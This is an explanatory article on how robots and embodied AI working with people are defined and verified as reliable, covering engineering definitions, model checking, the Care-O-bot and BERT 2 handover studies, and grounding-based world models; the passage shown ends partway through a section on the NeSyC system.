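# Defining and verifying the reliability of robots and embodied AI that work alongside people

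## What reliability means and why people complicate it

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts in the physical world through a body, such as a robot arm, a mobile base or a humanoid. For decades most industrial robots worked behind fences and repeated programmed motions, and buyers could judge them largely by counting breakdowns. Developers now also build robots for kitchens, hospital wards and shared workshops, where objects move around, the light changes and people give instructions in ordinary speech. The people who build, buy and regulate these robots do not all mean the same thing by "reliable". Some engineers call a robot reliable when they can prove that it stays within a written specification, in words or logic, of what it must and must not do. Other researchers call it reliable when it does what the people around it need and expect.

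A robot can meet its specification without doing what a person wanted. Suppose a robot with one arm and a camera stands at a kitchen table with two cups on it. Glare and motion disturb the camera image, so the software is sometimes wrong about what is where. A person says "hand me the cup", meaning a particular one of the two. The robot grips the other one, keeps its arm below the speed limit, spills nothing and places the cup in her hand. If the specification asked for a cup, delivered gently, the robot met it, even though she has the wrong cup. The robot could also bring the cup she wanted but violate the specification by swinging its arm too fast, without her noticing.

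### The engineering definitions

Most engineers take their vocabulary from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical technology and publishes its terms online as Electropedia. Electropedia's entry *reliability* (2015) defines the word as the ability to "perform as required, without failure", over a stated length of time and "under given conditions". Most of the later dispute is about the phrases "as required" and "under given conditions".

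The definition's phrase "as required" does not specify who sets the requirements or when. This hardly matters for a pump, because the buyer and the maker agree on a flow rate before delivery. For a robot at the kitchen table, the maker set some requirements months ago, and the person set another a second ago with a four-word request.

The phrase "under given conditions" limits the claim. According to a note in the same entry, these conditions include the mode of operation, stress levels, the environment and maintenance. For the kitchen robot, they would include the lighting, the clutter on the table and how recently someone cleaned the lens. It is much less clear whether they include an ambiguous instruction. One engineer may treat it as an ordinary condition that the robot has to handle, while another may treat it as a user error outside the claim.

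The IEC also has a numerical version. Electropedia's *reliability*, in the sense of a measure, is the probability R(t₁, t₂) of performing as required from time t₁ to time t₂ under given conditions; when the interval starts at zero, engineers write R(t). A made-up calculation shows how much hangs on the requirement. Suppose that the robot gets 20 requests for a cup in a day and drops the cup in 1 request out of 100. Suppose also that in 1 request out of 10 there are two cups on the table, and that the robot then picks one at random. If the requests are independent and the requirement is "deliver a cup without dropping it", the probability of a day without failure is

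0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

If the requirement is "deliver the cup the person meant", each request succeeds with probability 0.99 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9405, and the probability of a day without failure falls to

0.9405²⁰ ≈ 0.29.

The robot and its motions are identical in the two calculations. Only the requirement has changed.

Computer scientists have a parallel vocabulary that deals more fully with who decides what counts as correct. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines reliability as "continuity of correct service". Service is the system's behaviour as its users perceive it, and it is correct when it implements the system's function, which is what people intend the system to do. Service fails when it does not comply with the functional specification, or when the specification did not adequately describe the function, so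 a robot can fail even if it complies fully with its specification.

Avižienis and colleagues therefore accept that people may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and that failures "can be subjective and disputable". They use the term "inconsistent failure" for cases where several users perceive the same incorrect service differently and some perceive it as correct. Two people at the kitchen table could easily disagree in this way. The idea that a user's judgement bears on reliability has thus been in the mainstream literature on dependable computing for more than twenty years, and was not imported from psychology or design. The 2004 vocabulary does not, however, include a way to handle a function that changes with each spoken sentence.

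The same paper describes a chain of causes that helps to analyze incidents. A *fault* is the cause of an *error*, which is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *failure* is the moment when the service delivered to the user departs from correct service. At the table, glare on the lens is a fault from outside the robot. It produces an error if the software registers one cup where there are two. The failure happens when the robot hands the person the wrong cup, but it may never happen, because the cup the software registered may be the right one. Omitting the case of two cups from the specification is also a fault, and the robot can then fail even when the lens is clean.

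### Reliability beside safety, robustness and trust

In everyday speech, people use "reliable", "safe", "robust" and "trustworthy" interchangeably. Engineers distinguish them because a robot can have one of these properties and lack another.

Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. A robot arm that always hands over kitchen knives blade first, because its programmer wrote the grasp that way, performs as required but is dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey from several laboratories in mainland China and Hong Kong, notes more generally that a stable controller may faithfully execute an unsafe objective. Conversely, a robot that declines every request will probably never hurt anyone, but it will do no useful work. The survey identifies indiscriminate refusal and rare severe failures as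 the two ways a robot can score well on either safety or capability while falling short on the other.

However, a robot can't always ensure safety by doing nothing. The survey also notes that an immediate stop can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, bearing a load or in physical contact with someone. For example, a care robot that freezes while supporting a patient halfway out of a chair puts the patient in more danger.

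*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under a variety of circumstances, including unanticipated uses. NIST is now revising the framework. Avižienis and colleagues use the word more narrowly, for dependability in the face of faults from outside the system. A robot that finds the cups without error every noon for a month but misses half of them at dusk under a single lamp is reliable if the stated conditions are daylight. It is not robust in either sense, and that will matter more to a household that eats dinner after sunset.

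Trust is a judgement that the person makes. Avižienis and colleagues define it as "accepted dependence", meaning that one party depends on another and judges the degree of dependence acceptable. The judgement may be explicit, as in a contract, or unthinking, or even unwilling when the person has no alternative. They suggest gauging trust by how little provision someone makes for the other party's failures. If the person at the table holds her free hand under the cup as the robot passes it over in the first week, but stops doing so in the second, she has come to trust the robot, whether or not it has improved. A nurse may also distrust a delivery robot that has never made a mistake, and check every tray it brings.

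### Verification and validation

Engineers check two things before they accept a system, and the names for these checks are easy to confuse. *Verification* is checking that a system meets its specification. *Validation* is checking that the specification, and the system built to it, are what the users need. Electropedia's *verification* (2024) describes a check against "specified requirements", while Electropedia's *validation* (2024) describes a check against the requirements for a specific intended use. The Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, a wiki for systems engineers, summarizes verification as showing that "the system was built right" (SEBoK's *Verification (glossary)*) and validation as showing that "the right system was built" (SEBoK's *Validation (glossary)*).

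Suppose the specification for the kitchen robot has two requirements: the hand never moves faster than a set limit near a person, and after a request for a cup the robot delivers an object of the type "cup". Verification means checking whether the robot meets both requirements. An engineer can test the robot by running it many times. She can also check without running it, by analysing the code or by building a mathematical model of the robot and going through the model's possible states. *Formal verification* is the strictest form of verification, a mathematical proof that a model of the system satisfies the specification in every case the model allows. The proof does not cover cases outside the model, which may occur in the kitchen.

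Validation means checking whether the two lines are the right ones, and at this table they are not enough because they don't specify which cup. Even a complete and correct proof would not fix this, since it takes the specification as given. Avižienis and colleagues warn that specifications, like any other system, are likely to contain faults, and give this as one reason why analysis alone cannot settle whether people are justified in trusting a service.

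Testing has a related difficulty, which software engineers call the oracle problem. After each test, someone or something has to decide whether the output was right. A sensor can check whether the robot kept to the speed limit, but only the speaker can judge whether it chose "the cup she meant," and she may not have thought much about it before she spoke.

### Why a learned robot has no written behaviour

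Until fairly recently, an engineer could tell what a robot would do by reading its program. A program for fetching a cup had separate steps for locating cups in the image, computing a grasp and moving the arm. If nobody had written a branch for two cups, a careful reader could find the omission.

Many developers now use a *vision-language-action model* (VLA) instead, a large neural network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction directly into robot actions. For example, the network receives the current image and the words "hand me the cup", and outputs a short arm movement or a gripper command. The robot carries this out, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats until the task is over. Developers usually start with a network already trained on large collections of images and text, then train it on recordings of robots doing tasks, often controlled by a person.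 Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs resemble the recorded movements.

No one in this process writes a rule about two cups. How the robot responds to them depends on what the demonstrators happened to do in similar scenes, how the request is worded, where the cups stand and, with a noisy camera, the glare in that particular image. The weights are in a file, and the whole network can be treated as one enormous formula. But a reader could not identify any term in it as "cup" or "the one she is looking at", so there is no readable account of the behaviour to compare with the specification.

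Often there is no specification either. Schloss Dagstuhl, the German computer science centre, has scheduled a seminar for October 2026 on systems that combine software with physical machinery. Its announcement, *Advancing Testability and Verifiability of CPS with Neurosymbolic and Large Language Models*, lists the "lack of explicit specifications" among the difficulties that machine learning brings. A VLA's developers have shown the network examples of the behaviour they want without stating what that behaviour is.

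### The AAAI 2026 bridge programme

The disagreement over what to do about this became public at the annual meeting of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which runs a "bridge programme" of sessions meant to bring together research communities that rarely meet. On 6 October 2025, Ivan Ruchkin of the University of Florida announced a one-day bridge called "Making Embodied AI Reliable with Testing and Formal Verification" in *Call for Papers* (Ruchkin, 2025). He chaired it with Xi Zheng, Corina Pasareanu and Archan Misra. They expected 50 to 80 participants and asked for papers of two to four pages showing how the work would make embodied AI easier to test, interpret or verify.

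The title already contained an answer to how to make robots reliable. Three weeks later, a second call, *AAAI-26 Bridge CFP* (Zheng, 2025), set the goal of a shared research roadmap for "reliable and certifiable embodied intelligence". Most of its six topics followed from that goal, including the verification of neural components and formal guardrails for language models that make decisions for robots. The topic "Robustness under sensing noise, ambiguous instructions, and human-robot interaction" fit less well with the others, and it covers three conditions that are all present at the kitchen table.

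Kwok, Fernando and colleagues (2026) took up that topic in *Explicit World Models for Reliable Human-Robot Collaboration*, announcing "a radically different tack" that did not begin with formal verification. They wrote that placing the whole burden of reliability on verifiably correct learned models "might not be viable" when robots collaborate with people, but they did not claim that verification is useless elsewhere. Kenneth Kwok and Basura Fernando both sat on the bridge's programme committee, and some of their co-authors had earlier worked with Misra, one of the chairs, on robots that use pointing gestures to interpret ambiguous instructions. The sessions took place in Singapore, and AIhub, a news site for AI research, listed the bridge programme for 20 and 21 January 2026.

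The argument continued after the conference, and three views of reliability have come out of it and out of the older engineering literature.

- **Conformity to a verified specification.** A robot is reliable to the extent that someone has written down what it must and must not do and has shown, by proof where possible, that it complies.
- **Fit with people's goals and expectations.** A robot is reliable when it does what the people in the interaction mean and expect, which for Kwok and colleagues is the only thing that gives the word a meaning in shared human spaces.
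- **A bounded claim kept true over the system's life.** A robot is reliable for a stated task, in stated conditions and on stated evidence, and only for as long as someone keeps checking that the claim still holds, a position close to the agenda that Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Embodied AI Reliable*, drew from the bridge's discussions.

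## Reliability as conformity to a verified specification

Engineers who hold this view worry that tests may miss the combination of events that causes an accident, since even a robot that hands over cups all day meets a slightly different situation each time. A formal proof covers even the combinations that no tester thought of, provided the model of the robot allows them. A written specification lets a buyer, a maker and a regulator check the same claim without asking each user whether they were satisfied.

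Formal verification can cover far more variants of a system than testing can. *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Methods Join Forces for Reliable Autonomy*, a report by Jansen, Kochenderfer and colleagues on a 2024 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, includes a talk by Clemens Dubslaff of Eindhoven University of Technology on an aircraft velocity controller with redundant parts. He and his co-workers verified the reliability of more than ten billion variants of the controller in under two hours on a standard computer, whereas testing each variant for one second would take over 300 years.

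Aircraft control systems already have to meet guarantees of this kind. Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction*, give the example of a controller that must never be in take-off and landing mode at the same time and must be able to reach cruising altitude eventually. They want similar guarantees for robots that deal with people, and note that most models and algorithms for such robots lack them.

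On this view, if the robot brings the wrong cup, its specification has a gap. The engineers add the missing requirement, change the design and prove that it meets the new specification, so the mistake cannot recur in any case the model covers. They still need the user's complaint, but they use it to validate the specification, not to measure the robot's reliability.

### How a model checker works

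Many of these proofs come from a *model checker*, a program that checks whether a property holds in every possible execution of a simplified model of a system. A very small invented model can show the steps.

Suppose an engineer wants to prove that the kitchen robot never lets go of a cup unless a person is gripping it. She gives the robot three states: *holding* the cup out, *committed* to opening its hand, and *open*. She gives the person two states, *gripping* the cup and *not gripping* it, for 3 × 2 = 6 combined states. Then she writes down the transitions, meaning which states can follow which. Each step lasts a tenth of a second, and in any step the person may grip the cup or let go. The robot holds the cup until it senses a grip, commits in the next step and opens its hand in the step after that. Once the hand is open, nothing changes.

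Next she writes the property in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how things unfold over time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, give the standard definitions for linear temporal logic, which adds a few operators to the usual "and", "not" (¬) and "if … then" (⇒):

- G *p*: *p* holds now and at every later step ("globally").
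- F *p*: *p* holds now or at some later step ("in future").
- X *p*: *p* holds at the next step.
- *p* U *q*: *q* holds at some point, and *p* holds at every step until then.

The engineer's requirement becomes G ¬(open and not gripping). This is a *safety property*, which requires that something bad never happens. A robot that never opens its hand would satisfy it, so she also needs a *liveness property*, F (open and gripping), which requires that something good eventually happens.

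The model checker begins at the starting state, lists every state that can follow it, then every state that can follow those, and continues until it finds no new states or reaches a forbidden one. In this model it soon reaches a forbidden one:

1. The robot holds out the cup and the person is not gripping it.
2. The person grips the cup.
3. The robot commits to opening its hand, and the person lets go.
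4. The robot opens its hand and the cup falls.

Engineers call such a sequence a *counterexample*. Testers could run hundreds of handovers without seeing this one, because the person has to let go at just the wrong moment. The engineer can use the sequence to repair the rule, so that the robot checks the person's grip again just before it opens its hand and goes back to holding if the person has let go.

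The checker then returns another counterexample, in which the person is gripping at the second check but lets go during the step in which the hand opens. More checks won't help, because any sensor reading is slightly out of date by the time the hand moves. To finish the proof, the engineer has to write down the assumption that a person who is gripping at the last check will keep gripping for the next tenth of a second. With this assumption added, no execution reaches the forbidden state. She had probably been assuming it all along, but writing it down lets her colleagues dispute it and test it by experiment.

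The liveness property also fails. Its counterexample is a loop in which the robot holds out the cup forever because the person never takes it. Since the robot is not at fault, the engineer weakens the requirement to FG gripping ⇒ F open, which means that if the person eventually takes hold of the cup and keeps hold, the robot's hand will eventually open. The repaired model satisfies this weaker requirement.

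### The Care-O-bot study

Real robots have far more than six states. In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2016) applied the method to Care-O-bot, a commercially available mobile robot with one arm and a tray. The robot operated in the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House, an ordinary three-bedroom house near Hatfield with more than 50 sensors on its doors, seats and appliances.

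A database of 31 if-then rules determined the robot's high-level decisions. One rule makes the robot turn its light yellow and lower its tray if the tray is raised and empty. Webster and colleagues rewrote the rules in Brahms, a language for modelling people and machines that work together, and added models of the house, a clock and one resident. A program then translated the rules and models for SPIN, a model checker that engineers have also used on flood barriers and space missions.

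They checked four properties:

- If the person tells the robot to go to the kitchen, it eventually goes there.
- If the person tells the robot to go to the living-room sofa, it eventually goes there.
- If someone has been on the sofa for an hour with the television on, and the robot has not yet asked whether the person wants to watch television, it eventually goes to the sofa and asks.
- If it is 5 p.m., the robot eventually registers that the person's medicine is due.

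All four properties have the form G (request ⇒ F response). The first model gave the resident only six options each hour between noon and 9 p.m.: watch television, go to the living room, go to the kitchen, send the robot to either room, or do nothing. SPIN explored 302,160 states for three of the properties and 576,317 for the one about television. It found no violation and took at most 18 seconds per property on a laptop.

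The robot's rules were deterministic, so all the variation in the model came from the person and her surroundings. Webster and colleagues therefore spent the rest of the study making those parts of the model more realistic. They used a log of 569 entries that the house's sensors recorded while one person lived there for about four and a half days.

They first copied the log into the model, so that the simulated resident did the same things at the same times as the real one. The full log was too large for SPIN, so they could check only the first 21 hours. Since the simulated resident made no choices, the model had only one course of events to follow, with at most 114,501 states. A proof about one course of events adds little coverage, but engineers can compare the model's behaviour with the real robot's over the same hours. Any mismatch would point to a mistake in the model.

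The next version let the resident choose freely among 26 activities, 22 of them from the log. The state count rose to between 1.1 and 1.3 million, and each check took nearly two minutes. The model allowed only one activity at a time, but the researchers then noticed that some activities in the log overlapped, such as sitting in the dining area, eating and taking medicine. They made every combination in the log a separate activity, which gave 133. The final version had between 4.2 and 4.6 million states, and checking each property took about 14 minutes.

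| Model of the resident | Activities to choose from | States explored | Time per property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 | 302,160 to 576,317 | 10 to 18 s |
| Exact copy of the log (21 hours) | none | 45,272 to 114,501 | 3 to 8 s |
| Free choice from the log | 26 | 1.1 to 1.3 million | 104 to 111 s |
| Overlapping activities | 133 | 4.2 to 4.6 million | 848 to 872 s |

SPIN found no violation in any version. This is good evidence that the 31 rules do not block one another in a way that leaves an instruction unanswered, whatever the modelled resident does. A rule set of this size can easily contain such a conflict, and a person reading the rules could miss it.

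However, the result covers less than the English wording of the properties suggests. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a robot that reached the kitchen hours after the request would pass. The medicine formula only requires the robot's software to register that the medicine is due, although the original requirement was to remind the person. The researchers also assumed that every sensor was always right. If someone left a heavy bag on the sofa with the television on, the real robot might mistake the bag for a person and invite them to watch television, and running SPIN on this model would not reveal the error. The researchers described the four properties as a small subset of the robot's requirements, chosen to show that the method works.

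### Adding probabilities

A robot with noisy sensors and a slippery gripper will eventually drop something, so it cannot satisfy the specification "never drops a cup". Engineers can instead use *probabilistic model checking* to calculate how likely it is to drop one. They assign a probability to each transition between states in a model of the robot, and the checker computes the probability that an execution satisfies the specification.

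Take another invented handover. Each attempt ends in a correct release with probability 0.90, in a refusal and another try with probability 0.08, or in a drop with probability 0.02. The robot gives up after three attempts. It makes a second attempt only if the first ended in a refusal, and a third only if the first two did, so the expected number of attempts is 1 + 0.08 + 0.08² = 1.0864. Therefore

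P(success) = 0.90 × 1.0864 ≈ 0.978

P(drop) = 0.02 × 1.0864 ≈ 0.022.

In the remaining 0.0005 of cases, the robot refuses three times and keeps the cup. If the specification requires that a handover end in a drop with probability at most 0.01, written P≤0.01 [F drop], the robot does not meet it, even though it nearly always succeeds. Allowing more attempts would raise the drop probability slightly.

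Suppose the engineer took the figure of 0.02 from a data sheet for dry cups, but wet cups slip twice as often, so that the true values are 0.88 for a release and 0.04 for a drop. The probability of a drop within three attempts is then 0.04 × 1.0864 ≈ 0.043, about double the earlier result. Both calculations are correct, but the engineer can't tell from the mathematics alone which one describes the robot in the kitchen, so the proof is reliable only if the model is accurate.

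Engineers can, however, treat the uncertain probability as a parameter. If *d* is the probability of a drop in one attempt and *r* that of a refusal, the probability of a drop within three attempts is *d*(1 + *r* + *r*²). With *r* = 0.08, the robot meets the requirement only if *d* is at most 0.0092, which engineers can check by measuring *d*. Jansen and colleagues list models with parameters in place of fixed probabilities among recent directions in probabilistic verification, and mention their use for sensitivity analysis.

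### A proof compared with real handovers

Webster, Western and colleagues (2016), working in Liverpool and Bristol, made a real comparison of this kind in *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*. They studied BERT 2, a humanoid upper body that helps a person assemble a table by passing her objects. BERT 2 should release an object only if three sensor checks succeed: the person is looking at the object, she is pulling on it, and her hand is on it. The researchers required at least 95% of handovers to succeed for use in a factory, and at least 60% for a laboratory prototype.

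They first built a model of about 300 lines for PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. They had no measurements of the sensors, so they assumed each was right 95% of the time. They also assumed the person always looked, pulled and placed her hand correctly. PRISM calculated a success probability of 0.999995, far above the factory requirement. The probability that all three sensors were right at the same moment was only 0.95³ ≈ 0.86, but the modelled robot could keep reading them for up to 100 seconds, so it almost always got three correct readings eventually.

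In a physics simulation that ran the robot's real control code, 80 of 100 trials succeeded. The object sometimes slipped from the robot's hand before the handover began, a failure that the PRISM model did not include. The simulation exaggerated the problem, since the physical robot lost its grip in only 3 of 100 trials.

Ten volunteers, eight of them with a background in robotics, then each did ten handovers after a practice session. Of the 100 handovers, 88 succeeded, below the 95% success rate that the first model had seemed to prove. The robot lost its grip in only 2 of the 12 failures. In 3 others, the motion-tracking system briefly lost track of the object. In the remaining 7, the robot did not register the person's pull, and Webster and colleagues concluded from the recordings that these people had pulled more gently than the others. The largest error in the PRISM model was therefore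 its assumption about the person. It treated a missed pull as random noise that another reading would correct, but further readings do not help if the person keeps pulling gently.

The researchers adjusted the simulation to match the failures they had observed, and it then gave a success rate of 87.8% over 500 runs. They also revised the PRISM model, and its result came close to the simulated and observed rates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they had fitted both the simulation and the model to the same 100 handovers. They acknowledged that the overall success rates agreed better than the rates for each kind of failure.

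Critics and defenders of formal verification can both cite this study. Without the volunteers, the robot would have been cleared, on the basis of the proof, for a factory where it fails about one handover in eight. But comparing three methods showed the researchers where the model was wrong, which success counts alone would not have shown.

Such errors can arise because engineers often write the model by hand, separately from the robot's code. Jansen and colleagues describe how engineers at the German engineering company Bosch automatically generate a formal model from the code of a self-driving car's behaviour planner and check it during development. This removes copying mistakes between the code and the model, but someone still has to supply the assumptions about people.

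### Four techniques and what each can show

The BERT 2 study combined techniques because none is both exhaustive and realistic. Kress-Gazit and colleagues rank four techniques from most to least exhaustive. All four need a specification, and the more exhaustive ones require more computation and use cruder models.

| Technique | What engineers do | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Generate the robot's controller automatically from the specification | Every case in a coarse model |
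| Verification at design time | Check an existing design, by model checking or theorem proving | Every case in a somewhat more detailed model, or a counterexample |
| Runtime monitoring | Check the specification continuously while the robot runs | The actual run, as far as the sensors show it |
| Testing | Run the robot or a simulation of it and judge the outcomes | Only the cases tried, but with the most realism |

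A *runtime monitor* leaves the design unchanged. It detects when the kitchen robot's hand moves too fast near a person, so that the robot can stop or switch to a safe mode, but it cannot show in advance that the hand will never move too fast. A test can include wet cups, dim light and people who pull gently, but it does not guarantee how the next handover will go. Kress-Gazit and colleagues conclude that engineers need a combination of techniques in practice.

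### Generating behaviour from the specification

Synthesis, the most exhaustive technique in the ranking, removes the need to design a robot first and search for faults afterwards. The engineer supplies the specification and a model of the robot, and a program either finds behaviour that satisfies the specification or establishes that the model allows none. Tumova and colleagues describe the basic procedure for a robot that moves between rooms:

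1. Translate the formula into a *Büchi automaton*, a simple machine that reads an endless sequence of observations and accepts it if the machine passes through certain marked states again and again.
2. Combine this automaton with the model of the robot, so that each combined state records both where the robot is and how far it has got with the task.
3. Search the combined graph for a path that leads into a loop containing a marked state.
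4. Read off the robot's actions along the path and the loop.

Verifying an existing design uses nearly the same search, except that the program looks for a loop that violates the formula. The main obstacle is the size of the automaton, which can grow exponentially with the length of the formula, though it usually stays much smaller in practice. Under uncertainty, some formulas need an automaton of double-exponential size.

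The procedure satisfies the formula as written, and even specialists can write a formula that doesn't mean what they intended. In an example by Tumova and colleagues, a robot must keep visiting a kitchen, stay within range of the wifi and avoid an area with an epoxy floor. They write the last requirement as ¬G epoxy. By their own definitions, this only requires the robot to be off the epoxy at some point, so it may still drive across it. Forbidding the floor altogether requires G ¬epoxy. Their prose makes the intention obvious, but a synthesis program uses only the formula.

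Research on synthesis with people in the loop differs mainly in how it models the person. Tumova and colleagues find that many researchers treat people as a source of uncertainty or change in the environment, and let the robot revise its plan as people move. Others model the person explicitly, as an adversary, as a partner who shares control, or as someone whose behaviour is uncertain. Some use no model of the person and have the robot take feedback from her or give her guidance. The individual studies cited for these approaches date from 2015 to 2023. Tumova and colleagues suggest that synthesis could have a particularly strong impact in human-robot interaction.

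The guarantees a robot can offer depend on how the person is modelled. If a synthesis program treats the person at the kitchen table as an adversary, it has to find a strategy that works whatever she does, even if she lets go of the cup just as the robot's hand opens. No strategy can then guarantee both that the robot eventually releases the cup and that it never drops it. Tumova and colleagues list several options for cases where no strategy exists, including revising the specification, looking for behaviour that violates it as little as possible, giving the robot new skills and adding assumptions.

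Adding assumptions gives the specification the form "if the environment behaves like this, then the robot achieves that". One widely used fragment of temporal logic has this form and requires less computation than the full logic. However, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so if the person breaks the assumption by letting go early, the robot conforms to its specification no matter what it does next. A sensible engineer adds requirements for that case, such as lowering the cup towards the table before opening the hand.

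### What the holders of this view do not claim

Kress-Gazit and colleagues, leading advocates of formal methods in this field, call it "unrealistic to verify a complete human-robot system" because physical systems are uncertain, people differ, and the two influence each other.

They are especially doubtful about models of people. Engineers can reasonably use one model for every robot of the same type, but there is no model of a typical human. People also change while they work with a machine. They tire during the day, and as the machine becomes familiar, they cut corners and leave less room around obstacles. An engineer might confirm in the first week that people keep hold of the cup while the robot's hand opens, but by the third month they might reach for it without looking. Her proof would still be valid, but its assumption about the household would now be false.

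Kress-Gazit and colleagues see this as a reason to state the assumptions explicitly. Engineers then know when the guarantee stops holding, and can design the robot to *degrade gracefully*, losing performance in a controlled way when an assumption fails. This works best for robots whose decisions follow readable rules, as Care-O-bot's did. A vision-language-action model has no such rules to translate, and a working group at the 2024 seminar judged current formal methods poorly equipped for controllers that take camera images as input.

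## Reliability as fit with people's goals and expectations

Kwok and colleagues doubt that engineers can settle all of a robot's requirements before it meets the person it will work with, so they want the robot to work out some of them with that person during the task. Many engineers instead respond to controllers they can't interpret by looking for better proofs.

### The argument, premise by premise

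Their first premise is that interactions between people and robots are dynamic, ambiguous and subjective. All three apply at the kitchen table. The person may put the cup in the sink while the robot is reaching for it. When she says "the cup", she could mean either of two objects. She may want the cup placed in her hand, while her husband, who dislikes having a machine near his fingers, wants it left on the table.

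Kwok and colleagues conclude from this that context determines reliability, which "only has meaning in relation to the goals and expectations" of the people in the interaction. The premise supports part of this conclusion. If a request fits two objects, nobody can tell whether the robot succeeded without knowing which one the person wanted. But a limit on how hard a robot's arm may press against someone's hand stays the same across requests, and an engineer can test it without asking people what they expect.

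The claim that reliability is fit with people's goals and expectations is more informative, and easier to defend, if it covers only the requirements that people set or change during the interaction. The force limit also serves a human goal, since people want to avoid injury, but so do safety requirements for pumps and bridges. That goal therefore gives no reason to treat robots in kitchens differently.

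The robot and the person have to construct reliable behaviour "on-the-fly". If a requirement arises only when the person makes a request, no engineer can have verified beforehand that the robot meets it. An engineer can write a general rule in advance, such as "deliver the object the person means", but to follow it the robot still needs some representation of what the person means, which it can only fill in during the interaction.

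### What common ground is

Kwok and colleagues take their account of how two partners do this from the psychology of language. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use the example of two people at a piano, who have to settle on the same Mozart duet and match each other's entrances, loudness and tempo. The players could not begin without a large amount of *common ground*, which Clark and Brennan define as mutual knowledge, beliefs and assumptions.

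A belief is "mutual" only if each party also knows that the other holds it. Suppose a third cup is behind the kettle, where the robot can see it from above but the person can't see it from her chair. Even if she remembers leaving it there, the cup is not yet common ground, because neither knows that the other knows about it. When she says "that cup", a partner who relies on common ground will not consider the hidden cup.

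In *Common ground and the understanding of demonstrative reference*, Clark, Schreuder and Buttrick (1983) argued from experiments that a hearer generally needs common ground with the speaker to understand phrases such as "this man" or "that cup". Some psychologists doubt that such evidence is enough to show this, because when two people know the same things, a listener who uses only his own knowledge will usually pick the same object as one who works out what they both know. The two strategies lead to different objects in cases like the cup behind the kettle, so those are the cases in which a robot would benefit from tracking shared knowledge.

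Common ground also grows during a conversation. According to Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark (1992), a speaker chooses her words to suit the existing common ground, then works with her partner until both believe that he has understood. The new information then becomes part of their common ground. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) had earlier contrasted this conversational view with a "literary model", in which the speaker alone controls the process and the listener takes in her description as if he were reading it. A robot that accepts one instruction and then acts until it has finished is much like the listener in the literary model.

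### How partners establish and repair it

Psychologists use *grounding* to mean adding to common ground and maintaining it. Dillenbourg, Traum and Schneider, in *Grounding in Multi-modal Task-Oriented Collaboration*, studied it in pairs of people who solved a murder mystery in a text-based virtual world with a shared whiteboard. Besides stating facts and proposals, partners have to diagnose each other's state and give feedback. Dillenbourg and colleagues note that feedback can be a simple acknowledgement, often an implicit one, while things go well, but is a repair when the partners' understanding seems to diverge.

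After the request, the robot at the kitchen table might turn towards the white cup. If the person holds out her hand, she has implicitly accepted its choice. If she says "no, the blue one", she has begun a repair, and the robot should change both its movement and its record of what she wants. Kwok and colleagues cite studies of gesture and gaze as aids to the diagnosis, and studies of robots that give feedback through arm movements that reveal their intention.

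The murder-mystery pairs built several linked pictures of the problem rather than a single shared one, and Dillenbourg and colleagues found that the partners grounded different kinds of information in different ways. This suggests that a robot may need more than one update rule. A cup's position can change in a second, whereas "we are setting the table for four" may hold for the next ten minutes. Dillenbourg and colleagues had also tried to build systems that collaborate with people, and they warned that the usual definition of collaboration, a continued attempt to maintain a shared conception of a problem, is difficult to translate into work between a person and a computer.

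### An explicit world model

Kwok and colleagues propose to give the robot an *explicit world model*, a readable representation of objects, relations and human intentions that the robot updates and that people or programs can inspect. They do not prescribe a format, but they mention predicate logic, a language for statements about objects and the relations between them. In that style, part of the model for the kitchen might read:

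- on(white cup, table)
- on(blue cup, table)
- visible_to(person, blue cup)
- wants(person, blue cup)

The last entry is an interpretation that the robot may have inferred from a glance, and it could be wrong. By writing it down, the robot commits to one reading of the situation, which its later steps follow. Kwok and colleagues argue that such commitments resolve the ambiguity. Writing the interpretation down also makes a mistake easy to find, and the person or a checking program can correct it by replacing "blue" with "white". A vision-language-action model may contain the same interpretation in its internal activity, but it has no written entry to correct.

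Researchers also use the term "world model" for representations that nobody can read. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) considers the request "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile", and says a world model contributes knowledge of how the physical and social world is structured and changes. One way to build such a model is to train a single generative network on several kinds of data. That network could predict that a dropped cup will break without containing any readable statement about cups. *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) adds a "mental world model" of the user, which would help a robot anticipate what the user needs. Kwok and colleagues want a robot to have this kind of knowledge too, but in a form that its partner can examine.

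Such a model must update in real time and still be detailed enough to represent a social situation. Older symbolic systems managed this only in narrow settings because people had to write most of the content by hand. Kwok and colleagues report that their own earlier system, which combined learned perception with symbolic reasoning, still made errors in novel scenes. They therefore look to *neuro-symbolic* systems, in which neural networks supply the content and symbolic programs reason with it, and discuss two examples.

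### NeSyC

Choi, Park and colleagues (2025), in *NeSyC*, built a system that learns rules about actions, such as what must be true before a robot can pick up a block. A language model proposes the rules and a logic solver checks them:

1. The language model translates records of past attempts into logical statements. The system sorts the attempts into those in which the action worked and those in which it failed.
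2. The language model proposes general rules that would explain the difference.
3. The solver scores each set of rules by the share of successful attempts it explains, minus the share of failed attempts it wrongly allows. Rules that explain 9 successes out of 10 and allow 2 failures out of 10 would score 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The language model uses this feedback to revise the rules.
4. The solver uses the best rules to plan a series of actions. If an action fails, the system adds the attempt to its records and returns to step 1.

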